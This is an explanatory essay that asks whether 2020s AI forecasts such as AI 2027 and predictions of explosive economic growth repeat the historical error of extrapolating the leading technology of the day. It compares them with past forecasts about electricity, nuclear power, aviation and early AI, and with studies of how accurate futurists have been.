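# Do AI-centred forecasts of the 2020s repeat the mistake of extrapolating the technology of the day?

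## What is the error, and what do today's AI forecasts say?

For well over a century, engineers, officials and journalists have made public forecasts of what future machines will be able to do and how far they will change the way people live. One recurring mistake is the era-technology extrapolation error, which is to forecast the long-run future by extending the trend of the technology that is most prominent and improving fastest when the forecast is made.

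In the 2020s, the technology of the day is artificial intelligence. Some of its builders expect it to transform the world economy within a decade or so, and their critics suspect them of repeating the old mistake. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on a 2025 debate between the two camps, dkalish put the suspicion as a question: "haven't we gone through this before?"

A forecaster makes this error by picking the technology improving fastest at the time, extending its measured trend far beyond the data, and assuming that everything around it will keep up. The forecaster expects costs to keep falling, demand to keep growing, and firms, laws and habits to adjust in time. Most forecasting extends trends, and over a few years this often works, so extending a trend is not a fault in itself.

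In an early example from the electrical age, John Elfreth Watkins predicted in the *Ladies' Home Journal* in December 1900 that in a hundred years farmers would run electric currents through the soil to make their crops grow larger and faster. In the atomic age, Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers in 1954 that the next generation would have electricity "too cheap to meter". In August 1969, weeks after the first Moon landing, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun presented a plan to send twelve astronauts to Mars, leaving in November 1981.

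Only Watkins badly misjudged what the technology itself could do. Utilities built hundreds of working reactors, but their electricity was never as cheap as Strauss had predicted. Von Braun's ships might have worked too, but NASA's budget had peaked in 1966 and no government was willing to pay for them.

### Exponential growth and the S-curve

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time. This growth appears as a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor. When forecasters talk of extending a straight line, they usually mean a line on this kind of chart.

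An S-curve starts the same way but levels off as it nears a ceiling. In its simplest version, the logistic curve, the growth rate is r × (1 − N/K), where r is the starting rate, N the present size and K the ceiling. The quantity still grows at 99% of its starting rate when it reaches 1% of the ceiling, and at 50% when it reaches half the ceiling. The table compares a quantity that doubles every year with one that starts at the same rate under a ceiling of 1,000.

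| Year | Exponential growth | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

The two curves differ by about 3% after five years, which ordinary measurement error would hide, but after fifteen years one is more than thirty times the other. An observer in year five therefore cannot infer the ceiling from the data, however neat the line looks.

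That ignorance is a problem for sceptics too, because they can know that all growth ends somewhere, as the growth in airliner speeds did, without knowing whether the end is near. Someone who said in year five that the S-curve in the table had levelled off would have been wrong by a factor of thirty. A new technique can also take over when progress with an old one levels off. For example, computing moved from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and calculation kept getting cheaper throughout.

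### The forecasts on trial

The best-known AI forecast of the decade, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, is a story that follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain month by month. By early 2026, OpenBrain's AI systems make its research on algorithms go 50% faster. By January 2027 they can triple its pace. In March 2027 the company runs 200,000 copies of a program that codes better than any human, but the research goes only four times as fast as normal because coding is no longer the bottleneck. During 2027 the systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected the effect of AI over the following decade to exceed that of the Industrial Revolution.

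For the period up to the end of 2026, *AI 2027* relied heavily on "extrapolating straight lines" for computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. One of these trends came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, which found that the length of coding task an AI could complete doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and every four months after that. If the doublings kept getting faster, by March 2027 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person years. From 2027, the forecasters predicted faster progress than the straight lines implied, because they expected AI to be speeding up AI research by then. They considered this part of the forecast much less predictable, and thought that year's events could plausibly unfold about five times slower or faster.

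They did not assume growth without limit. In one worked example, the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every year until AI makes research a hundred times faster, and then halves every 3.65 days. The cost stops falling after another five to ten halvings, because the AI researchers have reached the same diminishing returns and physical limits that human researchers would have reached in five to ten years. Progress still follows an S-curve, but it is compressed into a few weeks.

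The year in the title was the authors' single most likely year. Their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were later. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which three of them wrote with two prominent critics, gives their medians for AI that can do virtually everything top humans can. Daniel Kokotajlo's was 2028, and Eli Lifland's and Thomas Larsen's were both 2031. By the time of the essay, in late 2025, Kokotajlo had moved to 2030, Lifland to 2035 and Larsen to 2033. Scott Alexander, another co-author, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the story as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario".

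In 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier again, even though Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put measured progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revising that to about 75%. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported in August that timelines had shortened only slightly further.

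The forecasts moved much more in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. By this they roughly mean that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

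Their main reason was an estimate by METR that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was advancing AI at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. Lifland and colleagues translated this into a 1.7-times speed-up from AI. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%, even in their most aggressive model.

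Most of their methods are still extrapolations. A straight line through recent gains in "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run, gives a date between July and September 2027. Extending the trend in the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and an exponential curve fitted to staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. None of the three allows for AI speeding up research any further.

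The forecast shows the first sign of the error, since AI is the fastest-moving technology of its day. It is less clear whether the forecast extends its trends too far, because they run only a year or two past the data, while Watkins looked a hundred years ahead. The forecasters make a larger leap when they infer from these trends that AI will replace researchers, because the measurements so far are of AI helping them. The predicted dates also depend on a few recent and uncertain numbers. METR would not have been surprised by any pace from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one.

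### What the forecasts imply for growth

Other forecasts concern the economy. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) defined explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% a year. He contrasted this with income per person in the most advanced economies, which has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years.

Two AI insiders have given growth figures for the coming decade that approach or exceed this threshold. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) quotes both. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February 2026 that AI could push growth to something like 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the decade ahead "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond". Both said "could" without stating odds, so these are claims about what is possible.

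Because growth compounds, such figures imply larger changes than they seem to. An economy growing at 2% a year is about a third bigger after fifteen years. At 10% it is four times as big, at 15% eight times, and at 30% about fifty times. Moll and Imas, both economists, recommend first deciding how much richer people will be in fifteen years, then working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich, which already sounds like a lot, takes only 4.7% a year.

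Amodei's own company has published scenarios with growth of 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% a year, and labels the last "extreme". His range lies between the last two. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) compares AI with broadband internet, which added about one percentage point to US growth in the late 1990s. It also criticises economic studies of AI because nearly all look at how much more people could produce, and few consider what people would want the extra output for. Most therefore take demand for granted, and the Mars plan failed because it did the same.

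*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects fourteen published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. Twelve are below three percentage points. The lowest, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, is 0.07 points, and the highest, from a model by the research group Epoch, is 30.

Those two forecasts differ mostly because of their assumptions. Acemoglu used estimates that AI could affect 20% of the tasks in the US economy and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years. With labour savings averaging 27% on the automated tasks, which make up 4.6% of all tasks, Acemoglu's model yields a productivity gain of at most 0.71% in total over the decade. In Epoch's model, AI takes over more tasks as computing power grows, and investors can put more than a tenth of world output into computing because the returns justify it. Ege Erdil, its lead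 author, regards the model as a guide to how its parts interact and does not personally predict average US growth of 30% over the next ten years.

Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reproduces a chart in which Cunningham sorts such forecasts into two camps. The "Economists and Institutionalists" almost all expect an effect below 3% a year, while the "AI Insiders" expect much more, in some cases as much as 30%. The chart is a collection of published forecasts, not a poll of either profession. The labels don't fully explain the difference, since economists can also reach high estimates if they start from the insiders' premise. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, for example, have an estimate of 18 points in Cunningham's list because they worked out what would follow if machines could do every task within twenty years.

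Debate has done little to narrow the disagreement. According to Asterisk, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which 89 experienced forecasters and 80 AI experts estimated the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100. The forecasters' median was 5% at first, and the experts' was 25%. After the two groups exchanged arguments, with rewards for predicting the other group's answers, the forecasters' median had fallen to 2.5% and the experts' was still 25%.

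In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario of exceptionally rapid AI progress, which they thought could raise growth a great deal. Overall, they still forecast that US output and productivity would be close to their historical trends in 2030.

### Three separate claims

People who argue about these forecasts often conflate three claims that a person can accept or reject separately: that AI capabilities will keep rising fast, that AI will automate research, and that the economy and society will change at the same speed.

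The claim about capabilities has the widest support. In a joint Asterisk essay, the *AI 2027* team and their critics Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan all thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat human experts on every capability benchmark the leading companies were then reporting. They disagreed about what that would mean. Kapoor and Narayanan hold that a top score on a test of software repairs does not make a system a software engineer, and they expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another fifty years.

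Automated research is a further step, because research needs experiments, computing power and judgement about what to try next, as well as the skills that benchmarks test. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate sharply once AI does all of this itself. Kapoor and Narayanan expect outside bottlenecks, such as a shortage of real-world data, to hold it back, though they concede that their whole position is more likely to be wrong if AI does start improving itself. Self-improvement would set AI apart from the technologies that earlier forecasts extrapolated, since power stations and rockets never designed their successors.

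Kapoor and Narayanan think AI's economic effects will spread over decades, as those of electricity did. Even people who expect rapid technical progress can doubt that the economy will change quickly. Moll and Imas call themselves extremely bullish on AI and believe that an explosion in capabilities is already under way, citing OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Yet they consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline for annual growth over the next ten to fifteen years. Double-digit growth would require, among other things, that automation reach the whole economy quickly, that people keep spending on the things machines make, and that firms see enough buyers to invest. Moll and Imas have bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033.

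## Why might AI forecasts be the same mistake again?

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski made the case against forecasts of this kind in *Web Design* (2014), a talk on his site Idle Words. He was speaking about the internet to a conference of designers, and began by asking them to imagine going back to 1965 and offering a Boeing engineer a look at air travel fifty years later.

That engineer was born around the time of the first powered flights. In the 1920s a Junkers G-24 carried passengers at 170 km/h. The DC-3 reached 333 km/h in the 1930s, Boeing's Stratocruiser reached 480 km/h in the 1940s, and in the 1950s the Boeing 707 crossed the Atlantic at nearly 1,000 km/h. Speeds had risen about sixfold in roughly thirty years. If they had kept rising at that pace, airliners would have flown at roughly 20,000 km/h by 2014.

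Manufacturers and airlines of the 1960s also planned for much faster travel. Boeing put its best engineers on the 2707, an airliner meant to fly at almost three times the speed of sound, while the Europeans and the Soviets worked on rivals. Boeing gave the 747 to a less favoured team as a stopgap, and designed it with a hump so that it would be easier to load as a freighter once supersonic jets took over passenger travel. Pan Am had a waiting list of more than 90,000 people for flights to the Moon. Cegłowski thinks the engineer would have expected Moon bases and routine supersonic travel between any two cities by 2014. The most advanced airliner of that year, the Boeing 787, flew slower than the 707.

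Engineers did build faster aircraft. The SR-71 spy plane flew at three times the speed of sound for decades, and Concorde carried passengers for about 25 years. Cegłowski blames diminishing returns for the failure of faster airliners to catch on, because every gain in speed took more exotic materials and far more fuel. He also blames unforeseen side effects, such as sonic booms and damage to the ozone layer. The US Air Force flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for six months before it accepted that the noise bothered people. Above all, the existing planes were good enough, because very few passengers needed to cross an ocean in three hours instead of six. Cegłowski had just flown from Switzerland to San Francisco in eleven hours for about a thousand dollars.

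### Could the same things stop AI?

AI is certainly getting more expensive to build. *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the capital spending of five technology companies at $380 billion in 2025, with forecasts that it would roughly double in 2026. Spending would rise like this if the technology had diminishing returns, but also if demand for it were growing rapidly. The spending shows only what managers believe, and managers have been wrong before. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone then needed.

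The comparison with aircraft is weaker on the price of existing technology. Air resistance rises steeply with speed, so supersonic flight always needed a lot of fuel, and airlines could not make it cheap by waiting. With AI, better chips and algorithms keep lowering the cost of any given level of ability, even as the most advanced models cost more. Diminishing returns could therefore slow progress in the most advanced models while last year's best abilities still become cheap enough for everyone.

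Side effects are a more immediate worry. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, say that fears about AI are spreading rapidly among the public. Moll and Imas add that AI-enabled cyberattacks could destroy enough economic value to offset some of the growth AI brings. Public anger can stop a technology that works. In 1973 US regulators banned civilian supersonic flight over land, which ruled out many potential Concorde routes.

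The SR-71 kept flying, though, because the ban applied only to civilians. If governments restricted AI products, developers might still use their best systems for internal research, where *AI 2027* expects progress to accelerate. Such restrictions would delay the predicted economic effects more than the predicted research progress. Only limits on the training or internal use of AI would slow both.

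Whether AI is already good enough depends on the job. Someone who wants help with a short email gains little from a better model. But VandeHei and Allen also call AI underwhelming in daily use, and nobody would have called the 707 underwhelming in 1965. The newsletter *AI 176 Part 1 Doing It Live* reports that its writer began to use AI as a fact checker and copy editor only with Anthropic's Claude Fable, because earlier models had not seemed worth the trouble. It also describes a company that spent about $165,000 on Claude to port a piece of software, a job that would have taken a top programmer three years.

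A faster plane can save a passenger at most the six hours of the crossing. A more capable AI can take on harder and better-paid work, so its value has no such obvious limit. "Good enough" therefore fits AI worst of Cegłowski's three reasons, at least while models still do some expensive work badly.

A trend can also continue but have less effect than people expect. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) cites the economist Charles Jones's point that an ordinary desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. US growth stayed at about 2% a year throughout. A forecaster in 1970 could have predicted the rise in computing power correctly and still been badly wrong about the economy.

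### How often were famous futurists right?

Cegłowski's engineer is imaginary, but the software engineer Dan Luu has checked the records of real forecasters. To avoid picking people who suited a conclusion, Luu took the names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, then scored their predictions that were old enough to judge. According to the forum post *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, Luu concluded that their record was "quite bad" overall.

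The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has claimed to be right 86% of the time, scored 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. Luu could not give a meaningful percentage for several others because their predictions were too vague, too few or too distant. One of them was Alvin Toffler, who in Luu's view tended to call trends important just before they stopped.

Kurzweil is the clearest case of a forecaster extrapolating the technology of his day. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would add more than a year every year. Luu estimates that life expectancy was then rising by about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with much of the worldwide gain coming from poorer countries catching up. Kurzweil knew that individual technologies follow S-curves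 and level off, but he assumed that another would always arrive to keep growth exponential. He expected the same of computer chips, though engineers in the industry were already discussing why smaller transistors would soon stop making processors faster at the old rate.

Favouring less fashionable technologies did not work either. Gerard O'Neill, a physicist known for his designs for space colonies, noticed that earlier futurists had overrated whatever was rising fastest, so he looked for underrated fields instead. Luu found that O'Neill's predictions were also poor, because he was just as optimistic about the fields he preferred.

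For contrast, Luu chose some people with better records. The programmer Steve Yegge was right about half the time. The economist Bryan Caplan was right every time, mostly by making cautious predictions and taking the other side of rash bets. Luu also admired the early leaders of Microsoft for their picture of the future, though their dates were too vague to score. Luu picked this group from memory and admits that this could bias the comparison.

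In Luu's account, the good forecasters knew their subject deeply and learned from their mistakes. The bad ones applied one or two big ideas to every subject and did poorly even when the ideas were true. *AI 2027* resembles the work of both groups. Its forecasters know AI well and grade their own predictions in public, but their most dramatic forecasts depend on one big idea, that AI will speed up AI research.

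### Why might insiders extrapolate too far?

Deep knowledge can mislead people when they apply it outside their own field. Moll and Imas suggest that AI insiders watch AI transform their own workplace and assume that the rest of the economy will follow. The economists also mention motivated reasoning and the appeal of growth theory's elegant mathematics.

Anthropic is an unusual place from which to judge the economy. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 AI agents working interactively worked six hours for every hour that employees did. Staff produced more code per person, closed more sales and processed more contracts. They were also reaching a limit, because even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

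*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that Anthropic ran the same month to compare its staff with the public. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least four-fifths of the work they do now. Only 5% of US workers expected that of their own jobs. Among people who already used AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of the US adults said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less.

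The more of their own work people expected AI to do, the more unemployment they expected. This pattern was much the same in both groups, as we would expect if Moll and Imas's explanation is right. The staff have had a different experience of AI, but they seem to generalise from it as everyone else does, without any special theory of the economy.

A Korean summary of the survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), adds that the researchers fed each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model. The median result for US growth in 2030 was 17.1% for the 1,334 staff and 5.4% for the 10,980 members of the public. Beliefs about how much time AI saves accounted for more of the gap than anything else. The model calculated these growth figures from the answers, and the staff did not themselves forecast 17.1%.

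When the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for their own growth forecasts, the median employee of an AI company expected 2.5% a year, the same as the median economist and the median member of the public. The famous insiders who talk of double-digit growth may not represent their colleagues' views. Asterisk instead attributes the disagreement between technologists and economists to the different beliefs they hold before considering the evidence about AI.

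Insiders may also be right but early. Wilmers and colleagues think Anthropic could be a leading indicator of what will happen elsewhere. Moll and Imas's explanation is a much stronger reason to discount what insiders say about hospitals or building sites, which they rarely see, than what they say about the pace of AI research, which they see every day.

### How did Cegłowski's own forecast turn out?

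Cegłowski told the aviation story to make a forecast. He thought computing in 2014 was where aviation had been in the 1960s, and that its exponential era was over. Around 2005 Intel had given up on a 7 GHz processor because it produced too much heat, and begun putting several slower processors, or cores, on each chip. Cegłowski granted that Moore's law still held in its original form, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. But he thought it no longer held in spirit, because programs no longer got faster by themselves. He argued that Intel could probably build a 20 GHz processor, just as Boeing could build a Mach 3 airliner, but that neither company would bother.

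He was right about the speed of single processors. Intel's fastest desktop chips ran at 4.4 GHz in 2014 and at 6.2 GHz ten years later, a small gain by the standards of the 1990s. But the number of transistors kept rising. Nvidia's largest processor in early 2014 had about 7 billion, and the one it announced in 2024 had 208 billion on two joined pieces of silicon.

Chip designers got there by putting thousands of simple cores side by side, which took further the approach Cegłowski had taken for a retreat. This design is of little use for loading a web page but ideal for training neural networks, where millions of multiplications can run at once. Cegłowski had judged the demand for computing by what people did with it in 2014, which was taking pictures, making calls and browsing the web. Phones were good enough for those purposes. He did not foresee a new kind of customer that would buy all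 the computing power it could get.

His remarks about AI were less accurate. He presented a partial simulation of a worm with 302 neurons as the state of the art in simulating intelligence, and said that serious researchers found progress "slow and linear". Two years before the talk, a neural network had won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Eighteen months after the talk, another beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. In 2026, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

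Cegłowski also predicted that the internet of 2060 would be recognisably the same as that of 2014. He may yet be right, since someone from 2014 would have little trouble using most websites today. His mistake about computing does not undermine his explanation of why airliners stopped getting faster, but it does show that declaring a trend over is also a forecast, and that a sceptic can arrive at that forecast by assuming that today's uses are the only ones that matter.

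### Is the record of futurists really so bad?

Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, challenged the idea that long-range forecasting is hopeless. He had a stake in this because he had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. The economist Tyler Cowen had asked how well past thinkers predicted the future, and had warned against looking only at those famous for being right. Karnofsky therefore chose people famous for something else, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century (Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein), and asked the research firm Arb to score the predictions in their non-fiction.

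Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the non-fiction the three had written, and Karnofsky reported the results for predictions made at least 30 years ahead. The table leaves out ambiguous cases. Its last column, the total minus the purely technical predictions, covers predictions about how technology would interact with the economy or culture.

| Writer | All predictions correct | What technology could do | Effects on economy and culture |
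|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% (23 of 52) | 73% (11 of 15) | 32% (12 of 37) |
| Clarke | 47% (129 of 277) | 51% (85 of 167) | 40% (44 of 110) |
| Heinlein | 32% (19 of 60) | 41% (14 of 34) | 19% (5 of 26) |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would study documents and read passages from books on their phone screens, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky called Asimov's record quite impressive and Heinlein's bad, and judged the three writers' combined record mediocre but far from clueless. He expects today's AI forecasters to do better because they put in much more work than novelists making casual remarks.

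All three writers were better at predicting what machines would be able to do than what people would do with them. The samples for Asimov and Heinlein are small, but the pattern matches the history of supersonic flight, where the engineers succeeded but the market did not appear. If the pattern holds for AI, forecasts of capabilities deserve more trust than forecasts of economic growth.

Karnofsky and Luu disagree partly because they used different sets of predictions. Luu gave Kurzweil a score of 7% on a list of predictions from Wikipedia. Karnofsky relied on two other studies, which scored the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. The predictions for 2009 were split about evenly between true or nearly true and false, while for 2019 the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. On either count Kurzweil was too aggressive, and his longer-range forecasts were worse.

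The percentage of forecasts that came true also means little without some measure of how difficult they were. Caplan scored 100% with safe predictions, and Karnofsky concedes that he has no clear standard for what counts as "fine". In *The Year 2000*, a well-known work of professional futurism, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener got about 45% of their forecasts right. The researcher Luke Muehlhauser reads them as having been 90–95% sure, which would make them grossly overconfident. Karnofsky argues that being right almost half the time about interesting questions is still useful if readers ignore the tone of certainty.

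### The forecasts that people remember

Neither set of scores measures how often extrapolating from the leading technology of the day turns out to be a mistake. People usually judge that from memory, and they remember the failures more readily. They still tell the story of Pan Am's waiting list for the Moon, but hardly anyone mentions the forecast that phones would have screens for reading, because such phones are now common and the idea seems obvious.

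In 1965, the same year as Cegłowski's Boeing engineer, Gordon Moore made one of the most successful extrapolations of the twentieth century. Moore, then at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, used a few years of data to predict that the number of components on a chip would double every year until it reached about 65,000 in 1975. The doubling later slowed to about every two years but continued for decades. Moore and the Boeing engineer were both insiders in the most exciting industry they knew, and both had a steep, regular curve to extend, so nobody could have told from the curves alone which of them would be right.

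Critics of AI forecasts also rely on the failures people remember. In *Closing the AI Hype Gap*, Hamel and Zanini (2026) respond to Dario Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. They point out that in 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. Hinton was wrong, and his example is a fair warning against confusing a job with the tasks in it. But people quote him on this far more often than they quote the sceptics of the same period. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) says that dismissing language models was normal when ChatGPT came out in 2022, and that this is already hard to remember.

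A fair count would need to start with a list of each period's fastest-moving technologies, based on what people wrote at the time, and include both the trends that continued and those that stopped. The story of the Boeing engineer shows that an insider with good data can be completely wrong, but estimating how likely that is would require such a count.

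## Have past forecasts about AI been too fast or too slow?

Researchers have made dated predictions about AI since the 1950s. The early deadlines passed long ago, so we can check the record of AI forecasts separately from that of forecasts about rockets and airliners.

### The forecasts that failed

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first AI programs, predicted in 1958 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. In his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. He could point to a few impressive programs, such as the Logic Theorist, which had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a founding work of modern logic.

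I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes alongside Alan Turing, was more careful. In 1965 he called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" before 2000, meaning one far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected this machine to design better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion". *AI 2027* relies on much the same argument.

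Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, gave the shortest deadline. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. The article was about Shakey, a wheeled robot that could find its way around a few rooms and push blocks.

The roboticist Hans Moravec had the most data. In *Mind Children* (1988), he compared the human retina with computer vision programs, scaled the result up to the whole brain, and estimated that a humanlike computer would need to perform 10 trillion operations a second. He then extrapolated the long fall in the price of computing to predict that a $10 million supercomputer would be powerful enough before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

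None of these machines arrived on time. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that lists such failures, notes that in Moravec's case the hardware kept to his trend but the abilities did not follow. By a rough count, a $700 graphics card passed his 10 trillion operations in 2017, thirteen years early. In 2010, though, nobody knew how to turn that much computing into general intelligence. Simon, by contrast, had seen programs succeed at logic and puzzles, which people find hard, and assumed that everything else would follow. Seeing, walking and understanding ordinary speech turned out to be much harder to program.

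Some of the forecasts came true late. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, and a year later a computer beat the world chess champion. Both took almost four times as long as Simon and Newell had allowed. The archive can't be used to work out how often early forecasters were wrong, because it leaves out predictions that came true. It also lists Good's forecast as falsified, although Good gave it only slightly better than even odds, and forecasts made at those odds should turn out wrong almost half the time.

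Later forecasts were more sober. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, written after the release of ChatGPT, looks back at a 2016 survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing high-school essays. It concludes that the researchers had, on the whole, got the pace "just right".

### What did forecasters expect in 2022?

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, mentioned earlier for its question on economic growth, also asked about AI's abilities. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it ran from June to October with 169 participants. Roughly half were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The rest were specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. Both groups took part in four stages of forecasting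 and debate, and the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four were about AI's test scores, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
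| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters put the odds against an AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025 at more than 40 to 1. The experts' forecasts were more accurate on every test, but they still considered each result less likely than not.

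The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so general pessimism about technology does not explain these misses. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did.

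The tournament also compared forecasters with a simple rule that extended each current trend. The rule had an advantage, since many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that never happened. Still, over three years or less, individual forecasters, including experts, did no better than the rule, and even the groups' combined forecasts did not clearly beat it.

### Have forecasters caught up since?

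For a while, forecasters repeatedly underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts by Todd and several groups with 18 months of progress. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most people's forecasts were lower, but the best score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and 94% by September 2026.

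The largest error was in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

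Todd attributes part of the error to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether a recent speed-up in progress would last. Todd's forecasts often fell between the old trend and the faster one, but the faster trend continued.

Company leaders' forecasts have instead been too fast. Todd estimates that things they said would happen in six months took between six and eighteen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks only one of five settled predictions as correct, that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025. The failures include Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions it can find, so its sample is small and biased towards rash ones.

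Some forecasters may still be too cautious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave even odds that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median superforecaster expected this in 2028. According to Todd, AI had reached three hours on the same measure in April 2026. If task length doubles every seven months, the slower of METR's two trends, AI would reach eight hours by about February 2027.

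### How did *AI 2027* do?

*AI 2027* contains enough numerical predictions to be graded. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated how fast each predicted quantity had moved, as a percentage of its pace in the scenario. Averages across the categories of prediction ranged from 58% to 66%. Averaging the fifteen individual predictions gave 75%, but nearly half of those were about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the category averages.

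The results varied widely. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. The scenario forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew at 104% of the pace in the team's original model, but at only 66% of the pace in the team's published graph, which contained an error.

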